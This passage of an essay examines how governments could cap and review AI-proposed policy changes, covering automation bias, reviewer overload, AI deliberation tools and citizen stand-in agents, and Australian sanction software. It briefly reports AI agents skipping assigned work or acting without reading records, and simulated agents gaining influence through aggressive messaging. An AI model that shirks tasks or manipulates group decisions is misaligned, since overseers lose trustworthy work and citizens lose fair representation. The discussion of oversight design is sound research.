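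Bagley doesn't want to abolish procedure. He describes choosing procedures as an optimisation problem, balancing efficiency against legal rights and public accountability, and admits that he has little good evidence on how most procedures affect that balance. Two researchers counted federal regulations over several decades and concluded that procedure had not obstructed rulemaking. Bagley answers that the concern is with rules that have large economic effects, which make up a small part of the count. He also concedes that procedure sometimes protects the people he wants to help, as when courts stopped the first Trump administration from suspending Obama-era rules without following the required steps. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein, who want government to build and deliver more, have taken up his article's argument.

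### Three replies

Defenders of a cap can reply that haste harms particular people too. When the system wrongly cancels a useful course, the warehouse worker who was about to start it is as real as the woman still waiting for an adviser. This is true, but it only shows that the service should compare the harm from both kinds of mistake without favouring either, as the earlier calculation of the break-even delay does.

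One reason to keep the old rule is that the public's representatives approved it, whereas nobody has approved the new one. This is a good reason to prefer a recent decision to an untested proposal, but it weakens as changing conditions alter the rule's effect. By 2025, for example, inflation had reduced the real value of the $7.25 minimum wage far below what Congress had approved.

A stronger reply is that we can know how much welfare waiting loses only if we accept average life satisfaction as the measure. Suppose the adviser rule raises the life satisfaction of 1.8 million jobseekers by 0.1 points and lowers that of the other 200,000 by 0.4. The average still rises by 0.05, and the delay still loses 12,500 point-years. But 200,000 people would each lose nearly as much as the Treasury's figure for becoming unemployed. Anyone who puts the worst-off first would say that the delay protected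 them and lost nothing that matters. The ministry can't answer by citing the average, because the dispute is about whether to use it.

This reply supports letting the public choose the measure, but it gives no reason to delay each change that follows that choice. It also doesn't apply to the exemption that would save three lives, which would be an improvement on almost any measure people might choose.

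Finally, a public can agree to fast changes in advance. In 1972 Congress linked Social Security pensions to prices, and since 1975 they have risen automatically. Pensioners, unlike minimum-wage workers, have not had to wait for a vote on each increase, and the increases are still democratic because Congress chose the rule. In *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay on how governments adopt AI, Enow suggests a similar arrangement in which elected representatives set broad limits and experts act quickly within them, subject to audit. If the public has really made such a choice and can reverse it, much of the conflict between welfare and self-government disappears. The conflict remains for changes that nobody foresaw, which a learning system exists largely to find.

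### Do fast results earn trust?

Van Kersbergen expects disenchantment with democracy to grow whether governments bypass democratic procedure or solve problems too late. If he is right, a government may not be able to avoid the choice by delivering better results sooner in the hope that people will trust democracy more. Through his project SLOMODEMO ("slow-motion democracy"), he aims to find out how serious this dilemma is. According to Aarhus University's *Slow-Motion Democracy*, the project will run for five years and cover eight democracies, including Denmark, India and the United States.

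One part of the project will test whether laws become outdated faster as technology and society change. Another will ask citizens and local politicians to choose between speed and procedure. In one planned question, scientists have found a way to cure a fatal disease by editing genes, but don't know the long-term risks. Some respondents will read that the disease affects a small number of people, and others that the number is rising rapidly. Some will also read that the research needed to rule out dangerous side effects will take one year, and others that it will take four. All of them will then say whether the government should bypass normal democratic procedures to allow the treatment at once. Van Kersbergen predicts that more people will agree when the problem is growing or the wait is longer.

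If he is right, people don't give procedure strict priority. But the question has only two versions of each fact, so the answers couldn't show how much welfare people would give up for procedure before switching. They also wouldn't show that people were right to switch.

Some of the preference for speed may also come from stress. In a second experiment, about 1,200 people will read descriptions of problems, and one group will also press a button whenever the number 5 scrolls past. Both groups will read the same problems, so if the distracted group is keener to leave decisions to a single leader, the problems themselves can't be the cause. A public that authorised a fast AI system under the stress of a crisis might likewise regret it later.

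As of May 2026, the university's project page listed no results. Aarhus University's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?* quotes van Kersbergen as warning against seeing slowness simply as a weakness and speed simply as an advantage. A more pessimistic essay in Engelsberg Ideas, *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?*, argues that trust which once lasted a parliamentary term now runs out within a news cycle, but it gives no supporting data.

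There is some evidence that people care more about results than procedure. In 2019 the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues reported a series of experiments on why people accept decisions they didn't make. Getting the outcome they wanted affected people's acceptance much more than the fairness of the procedure did. But accepting one decision is different from trusting a political system, and the experiments did not compare fast decisions with slow ones.

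Results can build trust only if people notice them and know who produced them. Nobody can feel a rise of 0.05 points, and a jobseeker who finds work sooner under the new adviser rule will probably never learn that the rule helped her. She is much more likely to notice that the rules changed while she was relying on them. The exemption for missed meetings is different, because the family of a man who nearly lost his payments while he was in hospital will know that the exemption let him keep them.

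## Can human review keep up, and could it be made faster?

A cap gives reviewers time, but if they catch no bad proposals in that time, the break-even delay falls to zero. Governments have tended to assume that reviewers will catch them. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use technology, published an analysis of 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they misjudge when to defer to an algorithm and when to overrule it. Requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the official who was supposed to catch them. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

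### How well do people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

More recent experiments have had mixed results. In one, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice that could contradict it, and could then switch. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a sample from West Point, the US Military Academy.

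Both rates are low, but participants had formed their own view before they saw the advice, while a reviewer at the employment service would usually see the system's proposal first. Her typical mistake would be to overlook something, such as the month of bad data behind a proposal to cut the subsidy threshold to 12 weeks. The experiment didn't measure such mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Rejecting a policy proposal takes much more effort than correcting a label, because the reviewer has to give reasons and may have to defend them to a minister.

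Professionals doing their own jobs seem to be more careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias had experts working on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, and the bias was much weaker in those where experts did a realistic task.

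The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some American child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers didn't follow the predictions mechanically, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. But these workers were making their own decisions about one child at a time, which is a different task from reviewing a rule that someone else has written for 2 million people.

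Good reviewers also have to know when to leave a proposal alone. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites comparisons in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers did. If the employment system is similarly good, a reviewer who trusts her instincts will reject some improvements.

The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers never reject a good proposal. Suppose instead that they reject one good proposal in ten as well as half of the bad ones, and that a good rule would have stayed in force for two years. If 80% of proposals are good, wrong rejections lose an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 104 = 8.3 weeks of benefit per proposal, while correct ones prevent 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 weeks of harm. This review does more harm than good even if it takes no time. If the system can resubmit a rejected proposal and get it approved three months later, the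 loss shrinks to about one week and the review is worthwhile again.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors after approving a long run of good proposals. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports from his own research that people grow more reliant over time on tools that simply give them an answer. When the tool later went wrong, they missed even obvious errors. He thinks time pressure and productivity targets make this worse, because questioning the system is harder for an official than agreeing with it.

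None of these experiments had officials review changes to a general rule. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. The earlier examples assumed that real policy reviewers would catch half of bad proposals, so that figure is still a guess.

### What happens when proposals multiply

Whatever that share is, it should fall as the number of proposals per reviewer rises. The US House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into sound legal text, already seems to have this problem. It now receives bills that congressional staff and outside groups have drafted with Claude and ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report based on interviews with eight current and former officials.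 Someone who has advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch.

That is one anonymous adviser's impression, and nobody has published timings, but it is plausible. A lawyer who writes a bill herself learns what the sponsor wants as she goes, whereas one who gets a finished draft has to work out which odd phrases the sponsor intended and which the chatbot made up.

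The office already had a heavy workload. In the Congress of 2023–2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. With the same load, each of the 78 attorneys it had in 2025 would prepare about 670 documents over two years, or more than one every working day. The office has 59% more attorneys than in 2019–2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and more than half have served for less than ten years. A legislature can fund more reviewers in one budget, but experienced reviewers take longer to develop.

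A simple model shows how the quality of review falls. Suppose the employment service's reviewers have 40 hours a week between them and a fifth of the proposals are bad. Eight hours of study on each proposal reveals the flaw in half of the bad ones, and another eight hours reveals it in half of the rest. The fourth column of the table shows the results if reviewers can start finding flaws at once, and the last column shows them if reviewers first need two hours to understand each proposal.

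| Proposals per week | Hours for each | Bad proposals | Caught if they can start at once | Caught if they need two hours first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 0.66 | 0 |

If reviewers can start checking each proposal at once, then when the number of proposals rises eightfold, they catch a third more bad ones but miss about fifteen times as many as before. If they first need two hours to understand each proposal, they catch fewer bad ones as the number of proposals rises, and at 20 a week they catch none, although they work as hard as before. They would do better to study five proposals properly and ignore the rest.

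Their results then depend on which five they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services in general, where oversight depends on both which outputs reach the reviewers and how competent the reviewers are. A system that could flag its own doubtful proposals would help, and systems seem to differ a lot in how well they do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review 39.2% of the time and the other 29.6%, so choosing the first would give reviewers about a third more work.

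AI agents can also create work by doing too little. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models on tasks from public services. The agents tended to read the records and then do nothing when they had discretion, and to act without reading the records when they had instructions. Someone then had to notice the missing work, or check a report against the records to find a wrong budget figure.

### Helping people deliberate

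A government could try to help the public deliberate faster instead of slowing the AI system down. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick one. The members then criticise the statement in writing, and the system revises it.

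In experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. One program can serve thousands of groups at once, but it doesn't save the members any thinking, because they still have to write an opinion and read the group's compromise.

*Generative social choice*, a method developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, produces several statements instead of one. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers have written about the hiring subsidy and the reviewers have time to read five statements. Each statement should represent about 200 people. The language model looks for a statement that some group of 200 would strongly endorse, sets those people aside, and repeats this with the remaining 800. If the model predicts people's reactions correctly, no like-minded group of 200 is left out. For example, 200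 rural jobseekers who can't reach the training centre would get their own statement, whereas an ordinary summary might mention them only briefly.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that summaries by language models systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions. They still think AI should help people deliberate by translating, summarising, keeping discussions civil, and asking questions that make people examine their own reasons. In one of Enríquez's experiments, a chatbot that only asked such questions, without adding any information, made people's positions less extreme.

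They distinguish between finding agreement and generating it. A platform finds agreement when it picks out a comment that both supporters and opponents of a subsidy have endorsed. Software that writes its own compromise, as the Habermas Machine does, risks replacing the discussion it was meant to help. One can reply that human mediators write compromises too and that participants remain free to reject the machine's, but the worry is stronger when participants are tired and the draft is good enough to accept.

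These tools mostly allow more people to deliberate, rather than making deliberation faster. Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow" because understanding other people and changing one's mind take effort that nobody can cut without losing the benefit. They want AI to speed up getting information, but not the thinking itself. That could still shorten the process. The average citizens' assembly spreads 19 days of meetings over 47 weeks, and some of the time between meetings is spent on preparation that software could speed up.

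### Agents that stand in for citizens

The tools so far need people to take part each time. If the employment system proposes a change every week, few jobseekers will keep writing opinions on each one. An AI agent that knows a jobseeker's views could respond for her.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 746 Americans recruited to match the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each person took part in three processes in random order. Every process ended with a policy that divided a budget among four priorities on a topic such as privacy or deepfakes.

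- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other citizens.
- With a stand-in, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on her behalf.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed her and wrote the policy by itself.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, the stand-ins 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, the stand-ins closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a measure of procedural fairness they closed 82% of the gap, which was statistically indistinguishable from closing it completely. The 68% slightly overstates how well the stand-ins did, since they closed only about half of the gap on the scores out of 10.

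It is harder to say how closely the agents matched the people, because the evidence is participants' opinions of their own agents. They generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. Some were less happy, and one felt her agent had been "steamrolled". Nobody in the experiment debated another person, and participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare using agents with a discussion among humans.

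The same paper reports large simulations, in which language models also played the citizens, and found two problems that would matter for policy. In 1,000 debates about rules for groups of AI agents, the agents agreed so readily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues switched to dividing budgets because that forced the agents to disagree. In 5,947 further debates, citizens got a policy closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the model, and agents built on Claude had the most. A recruitment agency with a good prompt and an expensive model could therefore outdo a thousand jobseekers with the standard version. Four in five human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

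In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI representatives to act as fast as the AI systems they deal with. They imagine a powerful company whose AI system gets permits for a construction project and displaces many people before polls or legislatures can respond. AI representatives of the people affected could negotiate limits on the project in real time.

The representatives would need more than a record of people's past preferences. Edelman and colleagues criticise generative social choice for extrapolating from preferences as if they never changed, and for using agents that aren't accountable to anyone to do it. They propose starting from values instead, using a method called *moral graph elicitation*. A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to in making a hard choice. Other participants then judge which of two values would be wiser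 to follow in that situation. Their answers form a network showing which values a population considers wisest in which circumstances, and a representative can apply it to a case nobody has discussed.

Suppose the employment system wants to raise the subsidy threshold from 26 weeks to 40. A jobseekers' representative might object within seconds that people at 20 weeks have job offers that depend on the old rule, and that the jobseekers it speaks for care about keeping promises. The representative would have to record this reasoning so that people could check it later. In a trial of the method with a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value hadn't won. But they were deciding how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, so the trial doesn't show that they would let software use their answers to make decisions that bind them.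 Edelman and colleagues leave open how such representatives could stay legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them in real time.

### Is predicted consent consent?

The obvious objection is that correctly guessing what someone would agree to doesn't mean she has agreed. If your neighbour knows you would lend him your car, he still has to ask. Likewise, a jobseeker hasn't approved a new rule if her agent approves it while she sleeps, even if she would have approved it herself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point about social contract theory in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

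A jobseeker could arguably consent to rule changes through an agent if she chose it, could see what it did and could dismiss it. Clients and voters likewise authorise lawyers and members of parliament to act for them without approving every decision in advance. This argument works well for a monthly rule change. With hundreds of decisions a day, the jobseeker couldn't follow what her agent was doing, so her power to dismiss it would mean little.

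Another reply is that jobseekers don't consent to most rules now. Officials guess what jobseekers want, often badly, and an agent that has interviewed them would guess better. That is a reason for officials to consult the agents, but the agents' answers still wouldn't count as jobseekers' consent.

The agents' guesses could also be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 55% of jobseekers oppose a change and the agents misread one opponent in five as a supporter. The agents would report 56% support, and the change would pass against the majority's wishes. Random mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel out in a large group, but agents built on the same model can share its biases. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with opposing political views drifted towards the model's position as they argued.

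Enríquez and colleagues have a different objection, which would apply even if the predictions were perfect. When people deliberate, they learn, come to understand each other and sometimes change their minds, and they get none of this from a debate they didn't attend. The stand-in experiment gives this some support. Participants' own budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 after their agents debated for them. The difference is statistically significant but small, so people seem to learn a good deal from being interviewed and then seeing the outcome. Since the debate included no other humans, the experiment can't show whether participants came to understand each other better.

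The objections have less force against agents that can only flag a rule for human review. If 2,000 agents predict that the jobseekers they represent would hate a new rule, reviewers have good reason to look at it closely, and they can do so without treating the predictions as the jobseekers' votes.

### Better decisions or better justifications?

AI could also help the people who check the government. Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American agencies have become so complicated that courts, Congress and the public can't understand what they do. These overseers can't judge whether an agency's decision was right, so they check whether the agency followed the correct procedure. More procedure makes government slower and even harder to follow. The Environmental Protection Agency's recent change to a single number, its limit for fine particles in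 the air, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions *scrutable*, meaning that outsiders could understand them without spending months on them. A judge could ask a model which assumptions a rule depends on and what would happen if one were wrong. How much this helps depends on the decision. At the employment service, AI could do a lot to help officials check whether a jobseeker has been out of work for 26 weeks. It could also help reviewers test an estimate of what a 15-week threshold would do. Caputo thinks AI should only lay out the choice when the question is whether the service should put the worst-off first. Letting a system settle such a question would be "values laundering", which means hiding a political decision behind a calculation.

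He also proposes that updating an agency's AI system should sometimes count as amending the rule the system applies, and should then require the same legal process as an amendment. This would close a gap in the laws on medical devices and high-risk AI, which regulate changes to the software but not the effects of those changes on policy.

The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, responds to an essay in which Caputo made a similar case, objecting that the reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones it acted on. If officials have already decided what they want, AI will help them write a more convincing defence of it. Government would become more active without becoming more effective, because officials' incentives would be the same.

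Broughel adds that AI may ruin public comments, one of the better sources of outside information. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write federal rules, and almost all said public comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work, so the agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Once anyone can produce one with no effort, officials may stop reading them, and people who know the subject will stop writing them. Fake comments were a problem even before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

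In a reply, Caputo accepts that agencies might put on "scrutability theater" and that the law would probably have to change their incentives. But he points out that courts, Congress and the public can also use AI, and can examine an agency's decisions without relying on the agency's own account of them.

Caputo and Broughel could both be right about different agencies. Caputo's reply works where overseers can get the data and have the power to act on what they find. Otherwise, Broughel's warning applies. The House lawyers' experience is closer to Broughel's prediction, since AI has so far given them more text to check.

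A policy optimizer would in one respect be easier to oversee than an ordinary agency, because its goal is written down and each proposal can come with a forecast. If the forecast is that a 15-week threshold will raise life satisfaction by 0.05 points, anyone can compare it with the result a year later, however elegant the justification was. That gives overseers some of the accountability for results that Broughel wants, though it doesn't show why the ministry chose that goal.

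### Which parts of the delay can AI shorten?

According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates gathering and organising knowledge, which AI can strengthen, from the judgment of legislators, who weigh interests and take responsibility for the outcome. The table divides a review at the employment service in a similar way.

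| Part of the review | Can AI shorten it? | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting alternatives | Yes | People may spend longer correcting the draft |
| Checking facts and estimating effects | Mostly | Someone has to check the doubtful cases |
| Summarising comments | Yes | The summary may leave out minorities |
| Hearing opponents | Partly | They have to find each other and agree on what they want |
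| Changing one's mind | Hardly | People have to do it themselves |
| Seeing results | No | An effect that takes six months takes six months |

Faster drafting would help reviewers as well as the ministry. If a model can draft a rule in a few minutes and estimate its effects, reviewers who prefer 20 weeks no longer have to accept the ministry's 15 weeks for lack of time to prepare an alternative.

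Checking facts is already getting faster. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) tested a language model on about 7,000 checks from 200 applications. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human intervention, because the model was either correct or made an error that an evaluator could spot at a glance. But these checks covered only whether an application was in order, not whether the project deserved the money.

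AI can do some of the work that now takes opponents weeks. A jobseekers' association that can examine only 17 rule changes a year could have a model read all 52 and point out the ones most likely to hurt its members. The association would still need to ask its members whether they minded those changes, and they might disagree.

The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose a review takes 13 weeks, with five spent on drafting, analysis and summarising, and eight on hearing opponents and deciding. If AI makes the first five weeks of work ten times faster, the review takes eight and a half weeks, about a third less. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below eight. The UAE's target of a legislative cycle up to 70% faster would be possible only if at least 70% of the time went on work that can be sped up, compared with 38% in this example.

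The time saved may disappear if reviewers want to see how a change works before they approve it. If they hold the hearings and do the analysis during a six-month trial, they will still need six months to reach a decision, even if the hearings and analysis take eight and a half weeks instead of 13.

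## How should a cap be designed, and how can it fail?

Reviewers can examine only a few changes properly, so a government has to decide which changes most need their attention. The cap should be tight, allowing fewer or smaller changes between reviews, when mistakes are hard to undo, a few people have a great deal at stake, people disagree about what the policy is for, or harm takes years to appear. In each case, good average results early on are a poor reason to let the system change policy quickly.

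A looser cap is enough where people agree on the goal, results arrive quickly and changes are easy to reverse. The service can then correct most mistakes before they do much harm.

Canada's government already grades automated decision systems in a similar way. Before a department automates decisions about individuals, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and assigns the system to one of four levels. Higher levels require more safeguards. The level depends partly on how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. An older version described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

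But the tool adds up points, which makes it a poor model for a cap. The impact section is worth 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answers there and no points elsewhere would, in principle, score 31%, which counts as "moderate impact". One serious feature, such as making decisions that can cause people to lose their homes, should be enough to tighten a cap, even if the data is good and the algorithm is simple.

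### Three caps for the employment service

The settings below are judgments, although the earlier calculations support some of them.

| Decision | What the system may do between reviews | Step cap | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of reminders | Change the timing once a week | One day earlier or later | One year |
| Allocation of support | Try one new rule | A quarter of newcomers | Six months |
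| Sanctions | Propose harsher rules, but not introduce them | One day's payment, at most once a year | Three months |

Everyone wants jobseekers to turn up to their meetings. The service knows within days whether a new reminder works, and it can switch back the next morning. The one-day step keeps one week of bad data from moving every reminder too far. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group that works with government agencies, argued generally for regulating such tools lightly when it advised the White House budget office on AI rules. It warned that the rules, read broadly, might require the Postal Service to let people opt out of machines that read the digits on envelopes, a technique from 1965.

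The allocation of support needs a tighter cap because results take about six months and people plan around the rule. A six-month interval is also close to the 22 weeks that the earlier formula gave when it included the time jobseekers spend adjusting. If a new rule starts in January, reviewers can look at complaints and early signs in July, but they must wait until the following January for six-month results from everyone who joined in the first half-year.

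The step cap limits how many people get something different, because the difference between an adviser and a training course can't be expressed as a number of weeks. The cap must still let enough people through for the service to learn from the change. If a change affects a quarter of the 2,000 newcomers each week, and half of that quarter stays on the old rule for comparison, the service will have 6,500 people under each rule after half a year. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 points in life satisfaction four times out of five. If the step cap were one newcomer in twenty, the service could reliably detect only differences of more than 0.2 points.

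Sanctions, which take money from people who miss meetings or turn down jobs, have all four features that call for a tight cap. Reviewers can approve only one increase a year, so that debts and evictions caused by the previous increase have time to show up. A milder rule can take effect at once. Taxpayers may object, but reviewers can undo it three months later more easily than they can undo an eviction.

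An Australian case shows why sanctions should be reviewed frequently even when the software's rule stays the same. Jobseekers there can lose their payments if they repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. In 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether cancelling a payment was the right response. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the software still cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. It did this to 964 people before the government stopped it in July 2024, about 27 months after the amendment.

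If the cases came at a steady rate, a quarterly review that compared the software with the law would have stopped them after about 107. The agencies' quality checks mostly looked at the content of individual decisions. A cap on changes would not have helped, because the problem was that nobody had changed the software. Reviewers therefore have to examine the rules in force as well as the proposed changes.

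### Should going back be faster than going forward?

The previous rule has already passed a review, so restoring it should need less scrutiny than trying a new one. Making a reversal wait for the next permitted change would also prolong any harm.

But a reversal is also a change. The baker who promised someone a job because of a new subsidy threshold may lose the subsidy if the service restores the old threshold. If a reversal requires little evidence, good rules won't last. In the earlier example of weekly comparisons, the better rule looked worse in about 29% of weeks. If one bad week were enough to reverse it, it would have only a 3% chance of lasting ten weeks.

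The service could therefore allow reversals on any day but require solid evidence for them, unless people are losing their income or homes. People who relied on the new rule should keep what they were promised under it.

Sometimes there is no safe earlier rule to restore. In Australia, an earlier version of the software would have had the same fault, so the only quick remedy was to pause cancellations of payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how long the department took to do this after the problem was discovered. The pause also covered only one of the legal powers to cancel payments, and 45 more people had their payments cancelled under another power before the department paused its use too, in September 2024.

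Restarting took much longer. The head of Australia's employment department (DEWR) said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused powers would return only once the decisions and software were working lawfully. Two powers returned on 26 October 2026, and DEWR expects the rest to follow in early 2027. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected even to this staged return in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, noting that the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the returning rules.

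It makes sense to stop sanctions quickly and restart them slowly, because a wrongful sanction usually does more damage than a missing one. The same approach would be harmful for a hiring subsidy. If one official could stop the subsidy because they suspected an error, and restarting it took two years, jobseekers could lose more from the pause than from the error.

### When should reviews happen?

As in the batch timetables, reviews should be frequent at first and can then be spaced further apart. After a change to sanctions, for example, the service could hold monthly reviews for three months before returning to its quarterly schedule.

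The gaps between reviews shouldn't keep growing, though, because labour markets and software change. Australia's sanctions system began in 2018, and in June 2025 a review by the consultancy Deloitte found that it had become increasingly unstable. A service that had spaced out its reviews after a few good years would have been checking the software least often when it was at its worst. A maximum gap of a year would limit this problem, and a major change should restart the sequence.

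Reviews can be held on fixed dates or triggered by results. Fixed dates are hard for a minister to avoid and easy for jobseekers' groups to prepare for, but a serious fault may appear the day after a review. A trigger can catch the fault sooner. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that challenges to individual decisions can reveal errors that affect many people, so appeals make a good trigger.

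Somebody has to choose how sensitive the trigger for a review is. Suppose ten sanctions are normally overturned on appeal each month, and a faulty rule raises the average to 20. A threshold of 20 successful appeals a month has about a 90% chance of catching the fault within three months and gives a false alarm about once in 24 years. A threshold of 15 has a 90% chance of catching it in the first month, but gives about one false alarm a year. For sanctions, one unnecessary review a year seems worth accepting to avoid two months of harm.

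An appeals trigger works only if people appeal. Australians whose payments the software had cancelled had no easy way of knowing that an official should have considered their circumstances first. A calendar trigger is a necessary backup for faults that nobody complains about.

Canada uses both methods. Departments must update their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent updates for systems that affect many people, have a high impact level or work in a fast-changing environment. The directive behind these assessments is also reviewed on a schedule. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lengthened the interval between reviews to two years but let the government's chief information officer request a review at any time.

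### May parliament give permission in advance?

Parliament could authorise a range, such as a subsidy threshold of 16 to 36 weeks, and let the system adjust the threshold within it. Elected representatives would then control the limits, and jobseekers would not have to wait for a vote on every change. Congress did something similar when it linked pensions to prices.

The range may come to have effects that parliament never considered. Suppose 300,000 jobseekers have been out of work for at least 16 weeks when parliament votes. Subsidising them all at £1,000 each would cost £300 million. In a recession the number might rise to 600,000, and the same threshold could cost £600 million. Parliament could limit total spending as well as the threshold, and make the permission expire a year after each election so that the new parliament has to decide whether to renew it. But a deadlocked parliament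 might let a useful permission lapse.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the US Congress approve each AI system intended for the most dangerous government uses, somewhat as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would first ban AI by default from certain areas, which could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. The president could then submit a detailed plan for a particular system, covering its safeguards, its permitted uses and who may operate it. Congress would negotiate over the plan and, if satisfied, pass an ordinary law allowing that system. Testing and narrow AI tools would not need individual approval.

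O'Keefe's main reason is that human officials restrain a president, because they can refuse unlawful orders and they fear prosecution and disgrace. An AI system might obey every order, and one system could eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design would matter at least as much as who heads the department. He also thinks Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can write rules for every possible one.

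O'Keefe acknowledges the concern that Congress is gridlocked and has little technical expertise, but he thinks an automated executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He proposes a new congressional office for AI research, with separate staff for the majority and the minority and some shared staff.

The law could list which later updates are allowed. Congress might permit fixes to security and user interfaces, forbid new, riskier uses, and let the system operate on a larger scale as confidence in it grew. O'Keefe also suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems. These would matter a great deal because, without them, Congress could withdraw its approval only by passing another law, which the president could veto.

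The employment service would probably fall outside his proposal, but a parliament could use the same procedure for sanctions. Approving only the software would leave the same gap as medical device laws do, so parliament could make a rate cap on the sanctions rule a condition of approval.

Replacing the underlying AI model is a harder case, because a new model may propose very different rules even if the change looks like maintenance. If every new model needed a new law, the service might be stuck with an outdated model for years. One compromise would be to run the old and new models on the same data and ask parliament for approval only if their proposals differed substantially.

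### Who may suspend the cap in an emergency?

A pandemic can put hundreds of thousands of people out of work within weeks, and a service that could make only small changes would do little to help them. A minister can suspend the cap within hours, even when parliament isn't sitting, but may also gain the most from keeping it suspended.

American presidents have kept many states of emergency in force long after the original crisis. Little recounts for History.com that a Senate committee found four outdated ones in 1973, including one from the bank crisis of 1933. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that ended all four and made any new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it.

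Renewing national emergencies became routine. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 was renewed again in November 2025, 46 years later. The one declared after the attacks of September 2001 was renewed in August 2025. Another emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, then continued as before.

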